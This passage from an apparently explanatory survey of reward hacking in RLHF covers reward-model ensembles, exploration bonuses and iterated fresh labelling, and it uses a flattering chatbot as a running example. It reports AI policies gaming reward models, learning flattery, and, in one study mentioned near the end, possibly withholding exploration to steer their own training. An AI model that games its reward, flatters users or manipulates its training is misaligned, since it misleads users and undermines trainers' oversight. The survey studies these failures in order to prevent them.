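| Reward model 3 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 3.0 |
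| Minimum | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The elaborate answer scores higher under the mean but lower under both of the other rules. The pessimistic rules have prevented some reward hacking if the third model's low score reflects a real fault, but they have rejected the better answer if that score is wrong.

The mean isn't really pessimistic, since one member that overrates a response by enough can make the mean too high. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no λ to tune, but it can score responses too low.

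Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one expression:

pessimistic reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over the members' scores r.

This can be derived by supposing that an opponent reweights the members to minimize a response's weighted average reward plus β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The opponent does best by weighting each member in proportion to e^(−r/β). This is the calculation behind the KL-anchored policy with the sign reversed, so weight shifts towards low rewards instead of high ones. For the elaborate answer with β = 1, the opponent puts 91% of the weight on the third model.

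When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to move away from equal weights, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, reweighting is almost free, and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, that is only the start of a longer series, and cutting the series short can go wrong. For the elaborate answer:

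| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | −1.00 |

At β = 0.25, the shortened version falls below the lowest score that any member gave, which no reweighting could produce. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the shortened version as a default, because small ensembles give little information about the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

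They also suggest setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, which would leave one fewer setting to tune, though they note that the two need not match. They ran no experiments, so it is unclear whether this works well. Changing both minus signs to plus gives an optimistic reward, which increases with uncertainty.

Every version of the formula depends on the models disagreeing. If all three had given the elaborate answer a 4, the result would have been 4 for any β, however bad the answer really was.

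### The first experiments on ensembles

Coste and colleagues borrowed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from earlier work on human preferences. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and they trained five proxy reward models on the labels. In the main experiment, each proxy had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The proxies differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate.

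The first experiments used best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

Next they trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the rest without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

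Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five proxy reward models during training. With noisy labels, it rose about two and a half times when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, in which the policy drifts towards responses that the reward models disagree about and the penalty stops most of the drift. Ensembles of four or five reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and the gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy.

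However, the flipped labels were random, so they favoured no particular kind of response. People often make systematic errors, such as preferring responses that agree with them, and five reward models trained on the same human judgements could all learn the same bias.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models for three tasks. The reward models learned from real human preferences for two of them, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For the third, writing summaries consistent with a source document, they learned from a dataset about whether one text follows from another. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, from which they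 built ensembles of five that either shared a pretrained base or had five different ones.

The 25 models scored almost the same on human comparisons held back from training. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models built on different base models each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, so test accuracy didn't show how differently they would behave once a policy was optimized against them.

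Ensembles selected better Reddit summaries than single reward models did, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Summaries selected by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with the mean of five models with the same base, and to 90% with the mean of five with different bases. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was worse overall. This is hard to reconcile with the advantage that Coste and colleagues found for the minimum under noisy labels. One explanation, suggested by Hahami and colleagues, is that the minimum discards all but the lowest score and so does badly when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

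In reinforcement learning, the scores given by the larger T5 model, which served as a judge, sometimes fell as training went on. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles built on different base models. However, the T5 judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it was judging. Ratings from a second judge, PaLM-2-Large, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more reward hacking. Neither founding experiment had people judge the final outputs.

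Some reward hacks survived even when the reward models in an ensemble were built on different base models. In the human data, about 8% of assistant responses were lists, among both the preferred and the rejected responses. After training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. Summaries from models trained for consistency became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models all rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

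### Errors that all the members share

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a small scoring layer on top, fine-tuned on human comparisons. When it extrapolates beyond those comparisons, its scores depend on which features of text the pretrained model represents and which of those features happened to correlate with human approval. Two reward models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same features, so they tend to extrapolate the same way.

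Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by taking the responses that one reward model ranked highest and scoring them with the others. Models with the same base also gave them high scores, while models with different bases scored them significantly lower. The gap remained at the largest model size. Even the models with different bases had the same architecture and learned from the same text and human comparisons, so they could still share many mistakes.

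Disagreement can't expose those mistakes because the reward models share them. Suppose model j has error c + uⱼ, where c is common to every model in the ensemble and uⱼ is specific to model j. Averaging over many models shrinks the contribution of the uⱼ towards zero but leaves c unchanged. The variance among the models depends only on the uⱼ, so they can agree perfectly even when c is large.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can detect an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble from their scores alone. For example, if every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as those accurate models would give if lists really were one point better. To tell the two situations apart, trainers need evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors.

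They also calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In Afrin and Shihab's audit, four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The four may be worth somewhat more than 1.5, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and any independent mistakes that judge made would look like errors all four shared.

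A second audit avoided this problem by using mathematics problems with known answers. Up to five judges chose among 32 answers written by a model with 360 million parameters. Using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one. On the 120 test questions, choosing by the judges' minimum score or with an uncertainty penalty yielded one more correct answer in each case than choosing by the mean. Only 3% of the small model's answers were right, so the judges had few correct ones to find, and the test could easily have missed a real advantage for pessimism.

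Adding reward models to an ensemble won't fix an error they all share either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies a KL-anchored policy trained on the mean of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. If the process is unbiased, the policy trained on the average model is the best the KL anchor allows. If the process is biased, a larger ensemble just reproduces the biased policy more reliably. The paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally, but its theorem accounts for the surviving hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

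In case B of the two-action model, where users approve of flattery more often than honesty, reward models trained on enough user judgements would all score flattery higher. More data would bring the models' scores closer together, so a pessimistic rule would have less and less effect.

Training the ensemble's members on preferences from different groups of people might avoid this. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims and Community Alignment's annotators didn't, so reward models trained on the two collections might disagree about responses that endorse such claims. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues gave every member of an ensemble the same training data, so they didn't test whether this would work.

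Training a diverse ensemble also takes a lot of compute, especially if every member needs its own pretraining. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead attached three scoring layers to one network of 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest score. Judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family, this did about as well as three separate reward models and avoided the decline that occurred with a single one. The saving in compute is attractive for trainers worried about errors in the scoring layer. But a judge from the same family may well have missed errors that come from the shared base network, and Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement among such layers was only weakly related to actual error.

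### Measuring doubt without an ensemble

A single reward model can also be pessimistic if something other than disagreement indicates when its scores are unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a reinforcement learning technique for encouraging exploration. In that technique, a small network learns to predict some fixed features of the situations a learner has met. It predicts badly in unfamiliar situations, so its error measures novelty. The original technique gives the learner extra reward for this error, while the paper's version subtracts the error from the reward.

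They trained a predictor to reproduce the internal features of a frozen reward model on ordinary responses from the policy. For each new response, they subtracted λ times the squared prediction error from the reward model's score. The method needs no new human labels, only prompts and the policy's responses to them.

They tested caution on best-of-N selection with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 responses per question. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so it did not come from people or a larger model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

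| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. That solution was also not in the required answer format, so part of the benefit may come from selecting answers in the familiar format.

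On the other two datasets, using the caution penalty alone worked best, so selection was better without the reward model's score. The penalty was replacing the scores with a preference for typical answers more than it was correcting them. That works if the policy's typical answers are good, but if the policy usually flatters, it would count against honest answers.

Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but gave slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well and so were worse at detecting them. The choice of features mattered more than the predictor's size. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor copy a randomly initialized network, as the original curiosity technique does, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 75%, compared with 81% when it copied the reward model's own features.

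Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also look for unusual responses, but they change the reward model first. The model compresses each response into an internal summary and is trained to keep as much information as possible about which response people prefer and as little as possible about anything else. This is meant to remove features, such as length, that happen to accompany approval.

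They then compare a policy's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Responses that exploited the reward were outliers in the compressed space, and penalizing distance from the ordinary responses discouraged them. Miao and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that space. Trainers can also count the outliers during a run and stop early if the number rises.

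The outlier pattern was checked on four language models and 15 datasets, and both reward modelling and the penalty improved results. But GPT-4 both identified the reward-hacked responses and judged which policy gave better answers. If GPT-4 rates a kind of flattery highly, neither test will detect it as hacking.

Another recent method, *gradient regularization*, penalizes steep gradients, which steers training towards policies for which small changes make little difference to the training objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a link between this flatness and the accuracy of the reward model, and reports finding the same link in practice. The method achieved a higher win rate than a KL penalty, with a GPT model as the judge. Like pessimism, it is meant to keep the policy where the reward can be trusted, but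 it does not estimate uncertainty for individual responses.

The most direct approach is to train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 responses. They then adjust the model to lower the scores of the picked responses relative to responses from a reference policy, while keeping it consistent with the human comparisons it was first trained on. Lowering a score that the comparisons support would worsen the fit to them, so the training mainly lowers high scores that the comparisons don't support.

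They trained policies and reward models of 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared the results with summaries written by people. The policies trained with PPO won the following percentages of comparisons:

| | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0 | 40.8 |

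Without an anchor, the policy collapsed when trained on the ordinary reward model but not when trained on the pessimistic one. The unanchored policy trained on the pessimistic reward had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference, compared with about 9 for the anchored policy trained on the ordinary reward, so a large distance is not in itself a sign of reward hacking. But it scored only 0.6 points higher than the anchored policy, so pessimism replaced the anchor here without producing clearly better summaries.

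The improvement was larger on a task where the true reward was known exactly. The policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the same language model supplied the training preferences and the final scores. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for the next-best method.

Xu, Kang and colleagues also prove that, given enough comparisons, their method does nearly as well as any best-of-N policy whose responses the data cover adequately. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that labellers' choices follow that reward. Labellers who like flattery violate the second assumption. A reward model that has to fit their choices will keep rating flattery highly, however pessimistic it is about everything else.

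## Rewarding the learner for trying what it has not tried

A pessimistic rule steers a learner away from responses it knows little about. If the learner flatters only because it has hardly ever tried honesty, the rule discourages the honest responses it needs to try. Trainers can instead offer an *exploration bonus*, which is extra reward for actions the learner knows little about.

A bonus for trying new behaviour is attractive mainly because the trainers don't need to know beforehand which behaviour is better. An anchor helps only if the reference policy behaves well, and better labels help only if the learner produces the answers that would earn them. A bonus makes the learner produce those answers, and ordinary feedback then reinforces them, provided the feedback favours what the trainers want.

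### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Economists use the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for a steady state that can last because nobody observes what would happen if they acted differently. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it for games. Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. Beliefs about what would follow from other choices can be wrong, because no one makes those choices. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming when the learner is able to believe the truth but other beliefs fit its data equally well.

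*Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin, 2018) studies games in which people who choose to be inactive get no feedback about the payoff they would have got from being active. Their beliefs therefore don't change and they stay inactive, so the number of inactive people can only grow.

Whether a learner escapes a misaligned steady state by experimenting depends partly on how much it cares about the future. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, give an example with two roads. Road B always delays a commuter by half an hour. Road A delays them by an hour with a probability equal to the share of commuters who use it, and otherwise not at all. New commuters expect a 75% chance of delay on road A. If they value tomorrow's travel time at less than a third of today's, none of them ever tries it. Road A then stays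 empty, so nobody learns that it would have no delays. Sufficiently patient commuters do try it, and as their patience grows, the share using road A approaches one half, where the two roads have the same average delay.

A general theorem underlies this. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that if players live long and are very patient, their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone responds as well as possible to what the others actually do. Their result required lifetimes to grow faster than patience, but Fudenberg and He prove that it holds whatever the relative speed.

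However, their theorem restricts the players' initial beliefs, and patience can fail without that restriction. Suppose option A always pays 0.5 and option B always pays 1. The learner starts out 90% sure that A always pays 0.5 and B always pays nothing, with the other 10% spread over every other possibility. It expects that trying B would probably mean giving up 0.5 for nothing. In almost all of the other possibilities, A would eventually pay something other than 0.5, which would show the learner that its main belief was wrong without it having to try B. So the learner keeps choosing A and waits for a different payoff, which never comes. Fudenberg and He prove that it never tries B, however patient it is. They also construct a game in which two players each wait for the other to take a risk, and neither ever does.

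Trainers therefore have a reason to impose exploration instead of relying on the learner to see its value. A learner that chooses B at random 1% of the time soon learns that B gives a reward of 1.

In the commuter example, exploration alone does not lower the average delay. It is half an hour when everyone uses road B, and still half an hour after patient commuters have discovered road A and split evenly, because each person who moves to road A slows down the others on it. To lower the average, someone has to change the commuters' incentives. A toll on road A worth a quarter of an hour reduces the share of commuters using it to 25% and the average delay to about 26 minutes, the lowest possible. But if commuters value tomorrow at less than half of today, nobody tries the tolled road, so the toll has no effect without exploration.

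More informative feedback can partly replace experimentation. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies players who suspect that all their models of the world are wrong, and proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of actions that can persist. If a flattering chatbot also learned how users would have received a correction, it would have less need to try correcting them.

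### How much exploration the two-action model needs

Xu and colleagues don't analyse exploration in their two-action model, but we can work out its effects from their formula for the learner's belief. Suppose the learner has settled on flattery. With probability ε it now chooses between flattery and honesty by tossing a coin, and otherwise it gives the answer it thinks is better. Half of the coin tosses produce honesty, so the share of flattery is 1 − ε/2.

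In case A, users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest ones. A learner that can represent the two approval rates separately will eventually escape with any fixed ε above zero. Suppose it initially estimates the approval rate for honest answers at 40%, and this estimate has the weight of 100 observed honest answers. It then needs about 100 real honest answers to raise the estimate to 60%. If ε is 2%, so that one answer in a hundred is honest, this takes about 10,000 answers.

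The learner has to keep exploring. If it tosses a coin on its t-th answer with probability 1/t², it gives fewer than one honest answer on average, however long it runs. If the probability is 1/t, the expected number of honest answers grows without limit, but it is only about seven after a million answers.

The restricted learner, which has to treat approval of one answer as the complement of approval of the other, needs far more. It flatters as long as flattery makes up more than

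(pH − 0.5) / (pS + pH − 1)

of its answers, which is 75% in case A. To get below that, it must act at random more than half the time. With ε = 0.4, flattery falls only to 80% of answers, which is not enough. With ε = 0.6, it falls to 70%, and the learner comes to prefer honesty.

Even then, the switch takes time if the learner remembers its past answers. After 1,000 flattering answers, it needs about 5,000 more to switch at ε = 0.6, or about 1,000 if it tosses a coin every time. The exploration can stop once the learner's belief falls below one half, because its honest answers then keep the belief there. Few companies would want a chatbot to decide thousands of answers by coin toss, even temporarily.

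In case B, users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 40% of honest ones, so both kinds of learner would still prefer flattery no matter how much they explored.

Esponda and Pouzo's *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that a misspecified learner's beliefs can stay wrong even if it keeps experimenting, and defines a stricter kind of equilibrium that is robust to experimentation. Full flattery in case A is robust in this sense for the restricted learner, since giving one honest answer in a hundred only lowers its belief θ from 0.6 to 0.596.

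A learner can also explore without anyone setting ε. In *Thompson sampling*, it draws one of its candidate models at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that model were true. It explores less as it becomes more confident. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze the case of two actions, two candidate models and normally distributed rewards, where both models may be wrong. If the models recommend different actions and each action produces evidence for the model that recommends it, the learner eventually becomes certain of one model. Luck partly determines which one, and it can be the one that recommends the worse action. If each action produces evidence against the model that recommends it, the learner switches back and forth forever.

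Case A has the first of these structures if the learner's two models are "60% approval for flattery, 40% for honesty" and "20% for flattery, 80% for honesty". Flattering answers support the first model and honest answers support the second. The learner's built-in exploration therefore fades as the learner becomes confident, whether or not it is right.

### Optimism against pessimism

Exploration favors actions the learner has rarely tried, whereas pessimism penalizes them. Suppose a learner in case A has given 1,000 flattering answers and 10 honest ones, and the uncertainty about each approval rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials.

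| | Flattery | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 10 |
| Estimated approval | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Estimate minus uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Estimate plus uncertainty | 0.63 | 1.12 |

A pessimistic learner subtracts the uncertainty and keeps flattering. An optimistic one adds it and chooses honesty. (The 1.12 can't be an approval rate, but it still works as a score for ranking the two.)

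The case for pessimism is strongest when the estimates are close. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example with two responses whose estimated rewards are almost the same. The slightly higher estimate is much less certain, so it makes sense to choose the other response. In the choice between honesty and flattery, the estimate for honesty is much higher, and the learner only lacks evidence. If the honest answers keep winning approval at the same rate, nine more of them would be enough for the pessimistic rule to choose honesty too, but a learner that always follows that rule will never collect them.

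Optimism also takes fewer trials than tossing a coin, because an optimistic learner stops exploring when there is nothing left to learn. In case B, with 1,000 flattering answers on record, it would typically give up on honesty after about ten honest answers. But it can give up too soon. In case A, there is a 0.8% chance that the first three honest answers all fail. Honesty's optimistic score is then 0.58, and a learner with this bonus would never try honesty again. Standard methods avoid this by making the bonus for a neglected action grow slowly over time.

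Such a bonus does little to help the restricted learner. With the same 1,000 flattering answers on record and the same rule for uncertainty, it gives about two dozen honest answers, out of the 334 it needs, before the bonus becomes too small to outweigh its belief in flattery.

Trainers can use optimism when gathering labels and pessimism when optimizing the policy. The learner tries uncertain responses and people judge them, then the trainers discount whatever is still uncertain when they optimize. In the example above, 40 more honest answers would raise the pessimistic score for honesty from 0.48 to about 0.66 if users still approve of 80% of them. The trainers could then choose honesty without relying on an optimistic estimate.

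*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) develops one method that is optimistic in online training, where new labels arrive, and pessimistic in offline training, where the dataset is fixed. Its theoretical guarantees in both settings are similar to those for standard reinforcement learning. Xu, Kang and colleagues, who train a pessimistic reward model on a fixed dataset, point out that collecting data online lets the learner seek out data on high-quality policies but costs more, because each training run needs its own labels.

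The division works less well if the company collects feedback from its ordinary users, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The released policy then both serves users and gathers data. If it is purely pessimistic, it won't produce the answers that its next version needs to learn from. Making it optimistic means giving users experimental answers. Paid labellers can judge these answers instead, but they may not react as users would.

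### Exploration bonuses for language models

In online RLHF, trainers collect human comparisons of the current policy's responses throughout training. Usually the only exploration comes from the randomness in those responses. If the best response is very unlikely under the current policy, labellers may never see it.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to train the reward model both to fit the human comparisons and to maximize the reward that the best policy can achieve. When the comparisons don't determine a response's score, the second goal should raise that score so that the policy tries the response.

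Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus doesn't work as intended under an ordinary KL penalty. The bonus then rewards the highest achievable value of the average reward minus the penalty.

The reward model can increase the achievable value without encouraging any exploration. If it adds five points to every response to a prompt, the achievable value also goes up by five. The fit to the comparisons and the best policy stay the same, because both depend only on differences between scores. A policy determines the rewards behind it except for this kind of constant, so the bonus does not push the reward model towards any particular policy. For several other measures of divergence, Li and colleagues find that the bonus harms exploration, because it pulls the policy towards responses that the reference already gives often.

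Earlier methods did explore in practice, because their implementations only approximated this formula. Li and colleagues' General Exploratory Bonus instead rewards the policy for putting less probability on the reference policy's responses, which leaves more for responses the reference rarely writes. In its simplest form under a KL penalty, the bonus is minus the average probability that the policy gives to the reference's responses. In their experiments, Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to the losing response in each comparison, so that it wouldn't make preferred responses less likely.

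They trained two language models for three rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained policy won against the original model under a KL penalty.

| | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
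| No bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Earlier bonus, exact formula | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Three earlier bonuses as implemented | 77.6 to 79.7 | 71.6 to 74.2 |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The new bonus adds a modest 1.2 to 2.6 points. The trained policies also wrote more responses that the reference model was unlikely to produce, so the mechanism seems to work. On a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4, two of the three versions beat the baseline and one did slightly worse.

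The gain was larger on hard mathematics. Li and colleagues removed every training problem that a Qwen model could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000 problems whose correct answers the model rarely found. After training without the bonus, the model solved an average of 56.9% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts. With the bonus, it solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. This resembles case A for an unrestricted learner, because a program checked the answers, which made the feedback reliable, and the learner mainly lacked experience of the better answers.

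Still, the bonus could reward flattery in a learner that has drifted into it. If the reference policy is honest 80% of the time, the simplest form of the bonus in the two-action model is 0.6s − 0.8, which increases with s, the learner's share of flattery. Honesty counts as familiar because the reference often gives honest answers, even if the current learner never does. Applying the bonus only to losing responses might reduce the problem. Li and colleagues also mention that trainers could use intermediate versions of the policy, instead of the reference, to measure familiarity, which seems safer here.

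Another approach changes which responses the labellers see. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, simulating human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their online method draws 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy and sends two of them for comparison. Ordinary online training picks the two at random, while the exploring version uses a model of reward uncertainty to choose them. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the exploring version matched offline training on 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that a million comparisons would match offline training on a billion.

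The tenfold saving does not come from exploration alone, because the method also updates both models continuously and adds a small positive nudge to each training signal. Without that nudge, performance collapsed after some time. The method can also only choose pairs from responses the policy already writes. If 1% of the policy's responses are honest, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16 will be, in which case no way of choosing among them will get an honest answer to the labeller.

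In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) argues that many bonuses rely on averages that are hard to estimate from the few comparisons available during training, so the policy may abandon a promising kind of response too early. Zhang adds a bonus, calculated from past data, for uncertain responses and reports better results than strong existing methods with the same amount of feedback.

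These experiments measure sample efficiency, or how good a policy becomes for a given number of labels. They don't test whether a bonus can change a policy that has already settled into flattery. The results make it plausible that bonuses would help where the problem is missing data, but a bonus that saves labels in ordinary training might still be far too weak to change a settled policy.

Recommender systems could provide more direct evidence. A platform can measure engagement only with the content it recommends. Dai and colleagues use this example to motivate their theory but don't test it on a real platform. A convincing test would be to recommend some items at random for a while, return to the usual rule, and check whether the recommendations had changed permanently. Even a lasting change would show only that the platform had found content with more engagement. If engagement isn't what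 the designers want, the platform is in the same position as in case B.

### What else exploration can find

Missing data can keep good behaviour in place as well as bad. Suppose a learner in case B answers honestly and wins approval 40% of the time. It has never tried flattery, which it wrongly expects to win approval only 30% of the time. This is an aligned steady state. An exploration bonus would lead the learner to try flattery, discover that it wins approval 70% of the time, and start flattering.

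The same applies to reward hacking. Suppose one response in 10,000 exploits an error in the reward model. In 1,000 responses, the policy has about a 10% chance of finding the exploit. If exploration makes such responses a hundred times more common, the policy will almost certainly find the exploit in those 1,000 responses, and ordinary training will then reinforce it. Bonuses based on uncertainty make this more likely because they push the policy towards unfamiliar responses, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

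With a frozen reward model, optimism has no compensating benefit, because nobody checks the scores of the new responses. When people label them, exploration can reveal an unknown error, but only if the labellers recognize it. If they score the exploit as highly as the reward model does, their labels will confirm its high score. A capable model may also hold back its exploration to influence the outcome of its training, a possibility that Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) investigate in *Exploration Hacking*.

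## Collecting fresh human labels on current behaviour

Exploration leads a policy to responses that nobody has judged, but a frozen reward model still scores them. Trainers can instead have people judge the policy's current responses in each round, then refit the reward model to these *fresh labels* before training continues. Suppose for now that people judge accurately but have time to judge only a small share of the responses.

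The main argument for collecting fresh labels is that more old ones may not replace them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the closest approximation on the responses in its data. If those responses all come from the original policy, even unlimited labels only give the best approximation for that policy. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would be better.

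Suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 10x − x², so that 500 words is ideal, and the reward model can only learn a straight line. From labels on answers of around 200 words, it learns that each extra hundred words adds 6 points. Training then pushes the policy to write 800 words. The reward model predicts a gain of 36 points over a 200-word answer, but the true quality is 16 at both lengths. More labels on 200-word answers would only confirm the slope, while labels on 800-word answers would show that each extra hundred words lowers quality by 6 points at that length.

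The reward model in this example is a misspecified learner whose errors both affect and depend on the responses the policy writes.

### The iterated loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure as an algorithm. Each round has six steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. A labeller picks the better response in each pair.
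3. The trainers combine the new labels with those from earlier rounds, or discard the old ones.
4. They train a new reward model on the result, starting from the same pretrained model every time.
5. They use this reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
6. They train a policy against the resulting reward, with a KL penalty, and this policy writes the responses for the next round.

They also have to choose which policy to start from in step 6. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' tests.

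In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons collected during training. Wolf and colleagues credit a 2022 Anthropic project on a helpful and harmless assistant with the first use of repeated rounds of labelling and training for language models. The project's reward models were unreliable for high-scoring responses because their training data contained few of them, and new labels on responses from better policies supplied more. Later methods shortened the rounds. According to *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), several methods from 2023 and 2024 refreshed the labels a few times per run, and another from 2024 collected a new comparison at every training step.

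Fresh labels provide little information about responses that the policy has stopped writing, because a comparison only shows which of two responses is better. If 1% of a policy's answers are honest and the rest are flattering, only about 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn pairs will contain one of each, compared with about 500 at an even split. There will be no such pairs if the policy always flatters. Trainers can avoid this by taking one of the two responses from another source, such as an older policy.

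### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for training chatbots on preferences. In place of human labellers, they used the 7-billion-parameter reward model from Coste and colleagues' work on ensembles and treated its score as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million in the main experiments. Each round used 1,000 newly labelled instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO, with a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001). They ran four rounds with eight random seeds, except in one setting, where they used four seeds.

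In the first round, the true reward turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, when each round restarted from the original model, the true reward stayed positive even at that divergence, for every method tested of combining the labels.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training the reward model on only the newest 1,000 labels, or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, worked much better than the first round but not as well as pooling. This ranking appeared by the second round.

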